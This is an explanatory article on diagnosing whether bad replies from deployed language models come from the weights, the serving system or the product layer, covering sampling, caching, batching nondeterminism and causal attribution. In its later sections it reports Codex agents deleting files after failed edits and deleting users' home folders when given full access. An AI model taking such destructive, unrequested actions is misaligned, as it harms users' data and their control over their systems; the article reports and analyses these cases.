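# Telling Model Failures from Serving Faults in Deployed Language Models

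## How a deployed language model produces a reply

A language model is a program that predicts text. Training fixes its weights, a very large set of numbers that the model uses to assign a probability to every possible next token in a text. A token is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as a number. A deployed model is one that people can reach through an app or a programming interface. Their requests pass through ordinary software that belongs to either the serving system or the product layer. The serving system is the hardware and software that carry a request to the weights and bring the reply back. The product layer is what a developer builds around the served model: standing instructions, default settings, the handling of conversation history, and tools such as web search. The cause of a bad reply may lie in the weights, the serving system or the product layer, and the reply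 alone seldom shows which.

In the autumn of 2025, for example, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, had become worse, and a team at OpenAI spent a week looking for causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reproduces one of the answers the team examined. It explains in fluent English where a program calls a certain function and concludes that no production code depends on it. Mid-answer, it switches to Korean but continues to make sense, advising what to change elsewhere if the developer removes the function.

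Several explanations would fit, each involving a different point on the path that a request takes. The weights might give the model a tendency to mix languages. The product layer might have added Korean text to the conversation, perhaps from a file the assistant had opened. The serving system might have mixed in data from another user's request, or corrupted the probabilities before the final choice of token. OpenAI traced the switch to a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose, but a reader could not have known that from the answer.

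### From a conversation to a list of numbers

Producing a reply begins in the product layer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the request Codex sends when a user types a single line. The request contains instructions written for the particular model, a list of the available tools, a message about file permissions, any instructions the user has saved, the current folder and, last, the user's line. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant) that indicates how much weight it should have. If the model's reply is a tool call, Codex runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything again, so one question can lead to hundreds of requests. When a long conversation approaches the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once, Codex swaps the history for a shorter substitute, a step known as compaction.

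The product layer can cause problems even when the weights and servers work correctly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes weeks of complaints in the spring of 2026 to three changes in the product layer of its coding assistant. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, one had a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, and one added an instruction to keep answers short. To users, the model seemed to have become less intelligent.

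The weights take one continuous sequence as input, so a fixed chat template joins the messages into a single string. It adds special markers where each message begins and ends, and a label for the message's role. In Codex, the developer's software controls only part of this string, because OpenAI's server sets the order of the opening items and writes the system message. Models learn a particular template during training, so a missing marker could make it unclear where the user's words end and the reply should start. Some other deviations are harmless. During the Codex investigation, Tibo and colleagues found two stray line breaks around the section that lists the tools, and concluded after analysis that they did not affect performance.

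Next, the tokenizer splits the string into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with its number in that vocabulary. The weights receive only these numbers. A person checking the request can easily overlook this step because they will usually look at the text. The same text can often be split in more than one way, so a mismatched tokenizer may produce a sequence that spells the right words in a form that was rare in the model's training data. If the tokenizer numbers the pieces differently, the weights receive numbers that stand for different words.

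### Sharing the hardware

Large services run on many machines. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published a year of records from one commercial platform in *A Year in LLM Serving*. During that year, 875,921 serving instances, or separate running copies of the models, handled 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models. A router picks an instance for each request. One simple rule for this comes from vLLM, an open-source serving engine that Gordic describes in detail in *Inside vLLM*. The rule scores each instance as four times the number of waiting requests plus the number already running, and the router picks the instance with the lowest score. An instance with three requests waiting and ten running scores 22, so the router would choose one with none waiting and twenty running, which scores 20.

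*Lodestar* (2026) describes routers that consider load and also compare the incoming tokens with what each server has recently processed, because a server that has already processed the opening of a prompt can skip that work. Nixon and colleagues found that balancing load conflicts with reusing earlier work, because spreading requests evenly scatters related ones across machines. The choice of server matters for diagnosis because it changes from request to request and the user does not see it. If one group of servers has an outdated configuration or faulty hardware, the router will send only some users' requests to that group.

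Inside the chosen server, a scheduler puts the request into a batch with other people's requests. Batching saves money because the chip must load the weights at every step, whether it computes one reply or fifty. Modern engines use continuous batching, in which requests join and leave the batch between steps. A new request first goes through prefill, a pass over its whole prompt, and then decode, which ordinarily produces one token per pass. According to Gordic, vLLM lays all the requests in a batch end to end as one long sequence and uses position numbers and masks to confine each request to its own tokens. An error in those numbers or masks could let one person's text influence another's reply. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates that even a correct server's output depends mildly on its load, because the batch size slightly alters the arithmetic.

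The model computes intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it reads, and it needs them again for each later token. The server stores them in the KV cache so that it does not have to reprocess the entire conversation to generate each new token. The cache takes a lot of memory. *Vesta* (2026) reports 10 gigabytes for a single 64,000-token request on one model. vLLM divides the cache into blocks that hold 16 tokens each by default, so 17 new tokens need two blocks. When a request ends, its blocks return to a common pool for other requests to use.

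Many requests start with identical text, such as the same long set of product instructions. Prefix caching stores the results for that text once and reuses them across requests. vLLM finds matches by computing a hash (a short fingerprint) for every full block from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. A match on the tenth block therefore implies a match on the first nine, and a single changed token near the start prevents reuse of everything after it. Bolin mentions a bug in Codex that prevented reuse by listing some tools in an inconsistent order from one request to the next. The bug only wasted time, because the server recomputed results it could have reused.

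It would be more serious if the cache returned a false match, or if the server overwrote a block that another request still depended on. The model would then compute its reply from a conversation that differs from the one in the logs. A stray block from a Korean speaker's request could conceivably make an English answer change language. Cache use also varies a lot between requests. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, most requests had either almost none or almost all of their prompt in the cache. The server may therefore compute replies rather differently for two people who send the same prompt.

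### Choosing the next token

After processing the prompt, the model produces logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. If a harmful or false continuation gets a high score, and the code computed that score correctly from the weights, this is a model failure. But the scores also depend on low-level numerical code written for a particular chip, and an error in that code can distort them while the server continues to run normally.

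The sampler uses a setting called temperature, written T, to turn the scores into probabilities, then draws one token. The probability of a token with score z is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. At temperature 0, the sampler always picks the highest-scoring token.

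Two further settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k highest-scoring tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to total 100%. The table below applies these settings to the point where the Codex answer changed language, using invented scores and a vocabulary of five tokens.

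| Next token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 (T = 1) | Top-p, p = 0.9 (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If | 3 | 64.1% | 86.5% | 43.9% | 73.1% | 66.5% |
| Removing | 2 | 23.6% | 11.7% | 26.6% | 26.9% | 24.5% |
| So | 1 | 8.7% | 1.6% | 16.1% | 0 | 9.0% |
| You | 0 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Korean word for "remove" | −2 | 0.4% | under 0.01% | 3.6% | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 1 with no filter, a working system would produce the Korean word about once in 230 draws. Doubling the temperature makes the word more than eight times as likely, and either filter excludes it. So an incorrect temperature setting, or a filter that fails to run, can make a rare output more common without any change to the weights.

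A single draw can also have a lasting effect. The chosen token becomes part of the text the model processes at the next step, so after one Korean word, more Korean becomes the likely continuation. Because a sound model will continue sensibly from a token that a faulty sampler picked, the fluency of the Korean passage is weak evidence about its origin.

Many services add constrained sampling, which forces the output into a required format. In Gordic's example, a request must return either "Positive" or "Negative". The engine sets the score of every other continuation to minus infinity, so the sampler cannot choose it. If the constraint is wrong, it can remove the token the model would almost certainly have produced and leave only odd alternatives.

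The server then converts the new token back into text and checks whether to stop. It stops at the model's end marker, at a length limit, or at a phrase the developer specified. Otherwise it runs another decode step. Mistakes at this stage tend to be more visible, such as a reply that breaks off early, garbled characters, or a tool request that appears on the screen as text because the software did not recognize it.

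### One model, many installations

A company runs the same model weights on several kinds of chip, often in data centers that belong to other companies. Anthropic (2026), announcing a purchase of computing capacity, says it runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. It says this lets it match each job to the most suitable chip and gives customers a more resilient service. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, gives similar reasons for OpenAI and adds that a choice of suppliers keeps prices in check. OpenAI's suppliers include NVIDIA, AMD and Cerebras, and it has also developed its own inference chip, called Jalapeño.

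Each kind of chip needs its own version of the numerical code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Anthropic as saying that it holds these versions to "strict equivalence standards". Despite these standards, faults affected some platforms and not others.

Cloud companies add more installations. Customers can reach Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has been available since September 2026 on Bedrock, Amazon's model service, where it runs on Amazon's own inference engine (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Bedrock can automatically move requests for some other OpenAI models between regions (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing*, 2026).

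In the newest arrangement, announced in Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (December 2026), Claude can run inside customers' own data centers, on equipment that Amazon operates. Model providers have no access to what customers send or receive there. This protects confidential data, but Anthropic cannot examine a bad reply unless the customer shares it.

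The right remedy depends on the source of the failure. Engineers can roll back a serving fault or withdraw the affected machines, and a developer can revert a product change, sometimes within hours. A failure that comes from the weights calls for retraining, or for restrictions on what the model may do in the meantime. The Codex investigation found all three kinds of problem. Tibo reports that OpenAI removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse and improved the way the product compacts long conversations. The team also found that the model sometimes deleted and re-created a file when an edit failed. It planned to train this behavior out of future models and to limit risky sequences of edits until then. Rolling back the servers would not have stopped the file deletions, because they came from the weights, and retraining would not have fixed the sampling bug behind the Korean answer.

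## What it means to blame the model or the serving system

To find where a failure came from, an investigator needs a standard to compare the reply with. The sampler draws replies at random, so the standard has to be a probability distribution over replies rather than a single correct reply. The reference behavior is the distribution p(reply | intended tokens, intended settings), which gives the probability of each reply when a correct implementation runs the weights with the tokens and settings the developer intended. Let q be the distribution of replies users actually get when they make the same request.

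A serving fault is an error in the serving system that makes q differ from p by more than ordinary numerical variation. A model-generated failure is a bad reply that also occurs at a comparable rate when sampling from p. A product-layer cause changes the tokens or the settings while the weights and the serving system work correctly, so the probabilities are correct for the altered request.

In April 2026, a Google engineer noticed that Codex kept putting the word "goblin" into code comments and variable names. *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the problem to errors in how it had rewarded its models during training, which affected every model from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.5. This fits the definition of a model-generated failure well, because the word would have appeared even if the serving system had worked perfectly.

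Because p and q are probabilities, it is easier to draw conclusions from them about error rates than about a single reply. Suppose an error appears in 10 of every 1,000 replies under p and in 50 under q. On average, at least 40 of those 50 requests would not have produced the error on a correct implementation, but we can't tell which ones from the replies alone.

A fault can also improve a system's results. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) simulated programs that handle payments while messages about those payments go missing, arrive late or arrive twice. One program, which shipped goods at the first sign of payment, lost slightly less money with the faults than without them because it sometimes missed a message that it would have wrongly acted on. A serving fault could likewise hide a model's failures, and repairing the fault would then make the service look worse.

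Deciding how large a difference between outputs counts as a fault is partly a matter of judgment. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes GRIEF, a tool that searches for bugs by sending generated requests to a serving system. When the same prompt leads to different tokens, GRIEF compares their probabilities. It treats a near-tie as harmless, since rounding can change which token is chosen, and a large difference in probability as evidence of a fault.

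### Testing by replay

These definitions suggest an experiment that replays two requests many times each on a correct implementation. One is the request exactly as the product layer sent it, and the other is the request the developer intended. If the failure recurs at a similar rate with both, it comes from the weights. If it recurs only with the request as sent, the product layer caused it. If it recurs with neither, the serving system is the likely source.

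In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this test to customer-service agents (models that carry out tasks in steps, usually by calling tools) in Meituan's food-delivery business. When possible, they replay a failed conversation while varying the model, instructions and tools independently. They blame the model only if the wrong decision recurs with the same context and working tools. They do not treat a change of instructions shortly before a failure as proof that the instructions caused it. If the replays cannot isolate a cause, the case keeps a "multi-cause or unknown" label.

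The experiment assumes that a correct implementation exists, that investigators know the intended input, and that they can measure whether the failure recurs at a similar rate. Each of these assumptions can be disputed.

### Which implementation counts as correct

If a company accepts two kinds of chip as correct, the model's probabilities will differ slightly between them, which gives two versions of p. The company can name one version as the reference and state how far the other may differ from it, but the limit is its own choice. When OpenAI withdrew older hardware that performed slightly worse, it could have described this as repairing a fault or as raising its standard.

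A harder objection involves compressed models. Quantization stores each weight with less precision, which saves memory but can change replies. Suppose the server runs a compressed copy perfectly, but a failure appears that the original doesn't have. Compression caused the failure if the original is the standard, but the failure is the model's own if the compressed copy is the standard.

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of failures in services that draw on several model providers, takes the second view. It lists unannounced quantization and switching to a smaller model under "Model Behavior". This grouping is reasonable for a developer who can see only that the replies changed, but it could mislead someone deciding whether to retrain the original model, which may not have the problem. The fairest basis for comparison is the model the company told customers they would get. If the company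 announced the compressed copy, that copy's failures are model-generated. The company should not attribute those failures to the original if that is the model it advertised, whether it made the switch by mistake or on purpose.

Sometimes serving programs handle the same request differently and none is plainly wrong. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent a request containing a list of tools to four serving programs. Ollama rejected it for the Phi-3 and Gemma-3 models before running the weights, while llama.cpp ran the same weights and returned a reply. With default settings, vLLM rejected the request for both models they tried, and SGLang accepted it but returned the tool call as ordinary text.

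The testing software had saved Ollama's refusals as messages from the model, so a simple count would have given Gemma-3 a score of 0% for valid tool calls, although the model had never run. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the prompt text instead, every turn from the 4-billion-parameter version was a valid call. For a request like this, p has no definite value until someone specifies how the server should handle the list of tools.

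### Whose input counts as intended

Users, developers and model companies can intend different things. In 2026, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, and many users rejected the new setting. Nothing had malfunctioned relative to what the company intended at the time, but this product-layer change had made replies worse than they were under the previous default. An investigator can use either comparison, provided they name it in the report.

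A developer may also deliberately choose a format that suits one model and not another. In Tang and Zheng's tests, Llama-3.2 averaged 82% valid tool calls when the request listed the tools in both a dedicated field and the prompt text, but 44% when it listed them only in the prompt text. Most of the Qwen models did as well or better with only the prompt text. Each average comes from only eight runs per model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

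Intentions also change over time. Jiang and colleagues judge each conversation by the company policy in force when it took place, because a refund that breaks today's rules may have been correct last month. Replaying an old conversation with current instructions would test a different request.

### How often the failure recurs

Ten replays without a failure would not rule out the weights as the cause of a rare one. If p produces a failure once in 1,000 replies, investigators need about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

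In the previous section's invented example, a Korean word had a probability of about 1 in 230 at one point in an English answer. A correct service would produce that word about 4,300 times in a million draws. A user who saw it might reasonably think something had broken, but the word is a legitimate sample from p. If the switch of language counts as bad, it is a model-generated failure. If the word appeared 20,000 times, the excess would need another explanation. In either case, the fix need not involve retraining, because a lower temperature would also make the word rarer.

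Agents are harder to replay because each step depends on the ones before it, and a second run could delete a file or issue a refund again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore uses simulated tools. It resamples the model's decision at one step, lets the run continue, and compares the outcomes. But resampling an early, irrelevant step also resamples everything after it, including the decision that mattered, so the irrelevant step appears to have an effect. To correct for this, Shah selects the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome by more than chance.

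Some serving faults damage the input, and the model's response to the damaged input depends on its weights. Suppose a user writes "delete the old reports, but keep March", and a server fault removes the last three words. The model deletes the March reports. The deletion would not recur with the full message, so the serving fault caused it. If the fault had garbled the sentence instead, one model might have asked what the user meant and another might have guessed. That difference comes from the weights, and an investigator can record the guessing as a separate weakness. The constrained-sampling bug that produced the Korean answer had a similar effect.

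If the first defect in a conversation came from a tool, Jiang and colleagues send the case for tool repair and do not train the model on it, even if the model made mistakes later. This keeps the model from learning to work around a broken tool. The rule is sound for choosing training data, but it undercounts the model's weaknesses.

### Failed patches and longer timeouts

OpenAI's October 2025 investigation of Codex shows how a model and its tools can cause a failure together. Codex edits files with a tool called apply_patch, which takes a list of lines to remove and lines to add. The model usually writes a valid patch. When it does not, Codex prompts it to try again. In some reported cases, the model instead deleted the file and tried to recreate it. Tibo considers this correct in principle, but it causes problems if something interrupts the agent after the deletion, or if the second patch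 also fails.

The deletion looks model-generated, because a correct server given the same error message would presumably produce it about as often. But the file is lost only if the first patch fails, the model chooses deletion, and something prevents the replacement. The loss would have been avoided if the model had corrected its patch or if the tool had kept the old file until the new one was in place, which requires no change to the weights. OpenAI addressed both the model and the tool by retraining and limiting risky edits.

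Users also reported that tasks were taking much longer, although OpenAI's monitoring showed no clear slowdown and latency had improved. Tibo reports that in a few sessions the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. OpenAI had designed GPT-5-Codex to be very persistent, and proposed making models better at handling long-running processes.

That explanation does not cover why the tasks ran out of time. One possible reason, discovered later, is that Codex, starting with a release on October 1, 2025, removed settings that tell programs where to find shared software libraries. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch describes finding the bug and timing a numerical task at 2.71 seconds with it and 0.239 seconds without it. OpenAI removed the code responsible in January 2026 and acknowledged in the note accompanying the *fix* that losing these settings "can cause significant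 performance issues".

No published evidence connects this bug to the sessions OpenAI examined, and it cannot explain complaints from September. OpenAI's October tests included versions from before and after the change but did not reveal the bug, perhaps because it affected only computers with certain library arrangements. The bug does make a joint cause plausible. In the invented example in the table below, a task normally takes 20 seconds and the bug makes it 11.3 times slower, as in johnzfitch's measurement.

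| Model's time limits | Tool works normally | Tool slows the task |
|---|---|---|
| One limit of 240 seconds | 20 seconds | 226 seconds |
| 60, then 120, then 240 seconds | 20 seconds | 406 seconds |

The model's habit of retrying adds no delay when the tool works. In the worst case, the user loses 386 seconds. The slow tool alone accounts for 206 of them, and the other 180 are added only when the tool is slow and the model retries. An engineer who read only the transcript would see the retries and might blame the model for the whole delay.

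### Reporting joint causes

Investigators who need to divide the delay between the two causes can use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the delay each cause adds over every order in which the causes could be added. The slow tool adds 206 seconds if it comes first and 386 if it comes second, for an average of 296. The retries add nothing if they come first and 180 seconds if they come second, for an average of 90. The two averages sum to the full 386 seconds.

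Analysts need to average because the apparent effect of one cause depends on what they assume about the other. Shah considers a run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. If one step stays wrong, correcting the other rescues the run, so each step appears fully responsible. If the analyst resamples one step and it usually comes out right, correcting the other appears to have no effect. In a simulation with a known answer, the Shapley method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps and almost nothing to a third, irrelevant step.

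Testing causes one at a time fails when either of two faults is enough to cause the harm, because repairing one leaves the other in place. Sharma planted known causes in 545 simulated payment episodes. Repairing one message at a time identified the cause whenever there was a single fault or two faults that did harm only together, but it failed in all 70 episodes in which either fault was enough. Searching for the smallest set of repairs that removed the loss found the cause every time.

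Leaving a possible cause out of the analysis is just as damaging. In one of Sharma's episodes, a program waited for a payment confirmation that never arrived, at a cost of $28. A dropped message and a reordered one together caused the loss, so the Shapley method assigned $14 to each. A method that can vary only the program's own decisions will always blame the program. Here it assigned all $28 to the program for not shipping at the start, when the program had no evidence of payment. Sharma tested only fixed programs, which can be replayed exactly, and no language models, which would need many runs per comparison.

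*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite omission. None of its five main categories is for behavior learned in training, so it cannot show how many failures start in the weights. The paper classifies 705 failures that people reported when running or fine-tuning open models themselves. Of the 239 cases of wrong output or behavior, it attributes 67 to incompatible software, 63 to incorrect settings, 41 to the tokenizer and related text processing, and 35 to quantization or numerical problems. These figures do show that many apparent model failures start elsewhere.

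Some methods for diagnosing agents name one error as the cause even when several contributed. If no single correction would make a run succeed, *DCFA* (2026) selects the error whose correction would reduce the failure most. When any of several repairs might make a run succeed, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) chooses among the repairs with preset rules that favor the step that introduced the error. Naming one error makes it easier to score a benchmark or decide what to fix first, but in an incident report it would hide other changes that could have prevented the harm.

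In July 2026, OpenAI's Codex deleted some users' files. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the cases most commonly involved users who had given Codex full access with no automatic review and no sandbox (a restricted area that limits what a program can change). The model tried to set up a temporary home folder by redefining $HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's own folder, and deleted the real folder by mistake. Either a sandbox or a more careful model could have prevented the loss. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 was a little more likely than GPT-5.5 to alter data it should have left alone. Slashdot quotes Sottiaux as saying that the system should not behave this way even with full access.

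Neither "configuration problem" nor "model error" fully describes this failure, which involved both the model's higher error rate and missing safeguards. The result alone is also a poor guide to the cause. Another Codex user lost a home folder that August, and Vaughan (2026), in *Data as Code*, attributes the deletion to Bash, a program that runs typed commands, which had executed text from a stored session file as if it were code. An observer who saw only the deletion might have suspected the same mistake as in the first case, or even sabotage.

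### Complaints when the weights have not changed

A company can truthfully say that a model's weights are unchanged while users get worse replies. Either a new serving fault, which changes q, or a product update, which changes the tokens or settings, can cause this. In 2026, Anthropic confirmed that its API and inference systems were unaffected, but the complaints about Claude Code were still justified.

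Replies can get worse on average even if p stays the same for every request, because the mix of requests can change. Suppose a model fails on 2% of requests in short conversations and 10% in long conversations that have been compacted repeatedly. If the long conversations' share of requests grows from 10% to 30%, the overall failure rate rises from 2.8% to 4.4%. Tibo describes such a change in Codex. A growing share of sessions used compaction, and OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session increased. Users were also connecting more tools, which made their setups more complex.

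A rise in complaints does not prove a decline either. Codex was gaining users and they were using it more often, so complaints would have increased even at a constant failure rate. At the start of the investigation, OpenAI saw no immediate evidence of a problem in its own usage or its main product metrics. To establish a decline, a company needs to compare failure rates on similar requests before and after the suspected change.

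## Why identical requests get different answers when nothing is broken

On most services, the same prompt sent twice at temperature 0 sometimes gets different replies, even when every part of the serving system works as intended. The sampler always takes the highest-scoring token at temperature 0, but the scores vary slightly from run to run. When two tokens are almost tied, this variation can change which one scores highest.

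### Addition that depends on order

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a limited number of digits, and they round after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The same happens with the next two 4s, so the total is 1,000. If the machine adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair again rounds to 1,000, but the second gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The exact answer is 1,012, but the machine rounded correctly both times.

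Real formats keep more digits, but the effect remains. Thinking Machines, an AI company, added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to the true total of zero.

The routines that produce a reply hardly ever let the order of addition depend on which core finishes first. When several cores share a sum, they combine their parts in a set order. Engineers long attributed the changing order to concurrency, reasoning that a chip's many cores work at once, and that if each adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order will vary. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave an explanation of this kind. In September 2025, Horace He and Thinking Machines quoted the paper's passage and disputed it. They multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time,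 although many cores were running at once.

According to Thinking Machines, the order of addition changes because it depends partly on the size of the batch. That size depends on how many other people are using the service, which a user can neither see nor control. Each routine gives the same result every time for the same batch, so if all the requests arrived again in exactly the same batches, everyone would get the same replies as before.

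*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two cores and a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in the batch, each core adds two of the numbers and the chip combines the two sums. If the batch contains four rows, both cores have enough work without splitting a row, so a single core adds each row from left to right. On the three-digit machine above, the same request would give 1,010 on a quiet server and 1,000 on a busy one. The other requests change only the order in which the numbers are added.

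### Where the order changes inside a model

Thinking Machines identifies three operations in which batch size can change the result of a long sum. One is normalization, which rescales the list of numbers that represents a token and requires the sum of their squares. In a large batch, each core can handle whole tokens. When there are fewer tokens than cores, fast code splits each token's sum among several cores to avoid leaving some idle.

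In matrix multiplication, every number in the result is a sum of products. The code divides the result into tiles and gives each core a tile. A result of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers contains only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep all of a modern GPU's cores busy, so the code may also split each sum among several cores. For small batches, it may switch to a different hardware instruction, which can add numbers in its own order.

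Attention computes sums across the tokens of a conversation, using their stored keys and values, so the order of addition can also depend on how the server divides the conversation. Suppose the code works in blocks of 32 tokens. A 128-token prompt then takes four blocks. But if the prefix cache already holds the first 80 tokens, and the code handles cached and new tokens separately, the cached tokens take three blocks and the 48 new ones take two, so the sum has five parts instead of four. A cache hit can therefore change the last digits of a score even though the cache returned the right data.

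Batch-invariant routines keep the order of additions fixed regardless of server load. For a conversation with 1,000 stored tokens, ordinary attention code might split the tokens into four parts of 250 to use four cores, and into a different number of parts when the server is busier. The batch-invariant version always uses parts of 256 tokens, with the remaining 232 in the last part.

### From a rounding difference to a different reply

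Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct. When the company repeated the test with batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 replies were identical.

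Rounding can change a reply when two continuations have nearly equal scores. Yuan and colleagues show a prompt for which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once the replies differ by one token, the model is continuing two different texts. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch most of them diverged again almost immediately.

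In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how close these ties have to be. At temperature 0, changing the chip can change the token only if it moves the top token's lead in score over the runner-up by more than the lead itself. Across 2.6 million token positions, the typical lead was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but at about 1% of positions it was below 0.1. A lead of 0.1 makes the top token only about 10% more likely than the runner-up. With the usual 16-bit arithmetic, changing the chip typically moved the lead by 0.063.

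Longer replies are more likely to change because every token is another chance for a change. If each token has probability p of changing, a reply of L tokens changes somewhere with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L. When p is 1 in 1,000, a 1,000-token reply has a 63% chance of changing. When Cooper and colleagues applied this formula to their measurements, it typically predicted about 1.5 times as many changed replies as they observed, which is close for a formula that treats every token as independent.

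### Differences between number formats and chips

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They also compared three number formats. The table gives their results on two sets of math problems for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning. Each spread is a standard deviation across the 12 setups.

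| Format | Binary digits kept after the first | Spread in accuracy, AIME'24 | Spread in accuracy, MATH500 | Spread in reply length, AIME'24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 7 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 (16 bits) | 10 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 (32 bits) | 23 | 0 | 0.12 points | 0 |

An example from the same study shows why BF16, the commonly used format, does worst. Just above 1, the numbers that BF16 can store are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 then gives 1.0078. If the machine adds 1 and 0.0016 first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 still leaves it at 1. FP32 gives the same total in either order.

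The 9-point spread in accuracy exaggerates the practical effect, because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the spread was about 1 point. More than 90% of the replies differed somewhere between setups, but most of those differences evidently did not change whether the answer was right. With FP32, only 2.2% of replies differed.

Cooper and colleagues later tested three types of NVIDIA chip. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of chip types, depending on the model and the test. Repeated runs on a single type of chip differed in up to 25% of comparisons.

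In the same study, a change in the prompt looked like hardware variation. The chat template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When a set of tests ran past midnight, the prompts no longer matched, and up to 37.6% of replies differed between chips in tests that otherwise showed no differences. Investigators should therefore check that the tokens sent to the model are identical before attributing a difference to rounding.

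In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) looked at token probabilities instead of finished text. They ran each prompt 50 times, in batches with other prompts, on three NVIDIA chips and Huawei's Ascend 910. Among the ten most likely tokens at each position, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was similar in size across models from four companies, all four chips, and versions of one model ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

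Probabilities in the middle of the range moved most. If only two tokens are plausible and one has probability p, changing its lead in score by a small amount d changes p by about p(1 − p)d. When d is 0.06, a probability of 50% moves by 1.5 percentage points, but one of 99% moves by only 0.06. Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding also affects replies at temperatures above 0. In a single reply, however, nobody could distinguish the effect of a 1.5-point change from the sampler's randomness.

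The studies disagree about batch size. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in small batches, and Fu and colleagues found more in large ones. Yuan's group varied the number of GPUs while Fu's always used one, which may explain the difference. A company can't safely assume that either trend applies to its own servers.

### What identical replies cost

Thinking Machines timed 1,000 short replies from an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. vLLM took 26 seconds with its standard routines and 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version. Better attention code reduced the 55 seconds to 42. The company had made little effort to optimize the batch-invariant routines and considered their speed usable.

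Gond and colleagues object that a request for deterministic output slows down the whole batch, including requests from users who don't need determinism. They ran ten ordinary requests on SGLang, which produced 845 tokens per second in total. An eleventh ordinary request raised the total to 931. When the eleventh request required deterministic output instead, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the total fell to 415. They also found the batch-invariant matrix multiplication from Thinking Machines 63% slower than the standard routine, whereas Thinking Machines had reported a loss of about 20%. The two groups used different hardware and matrix sizes, so both figures may be right.

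Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens in the ordinary way, then checks them only if the request needs determinism. The check recomputes a fixed number of recent tokens in a batch of fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same. If a token differs, the server replaces it with the token from the check, discards everything after it and continues from there. The server also replaces the KV cache entries for those tokens, because rounding differences in the cache could alter later tokens. For these requests, users see only checked text. In the eleven-request test, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second.

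Checking more tokens at a time uses the chip more efficiently, but the server has to redo more work when a check finds a mismatch. It had to regenerate about 7% of tokens with 32 tokens per check and 46% with 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests together.

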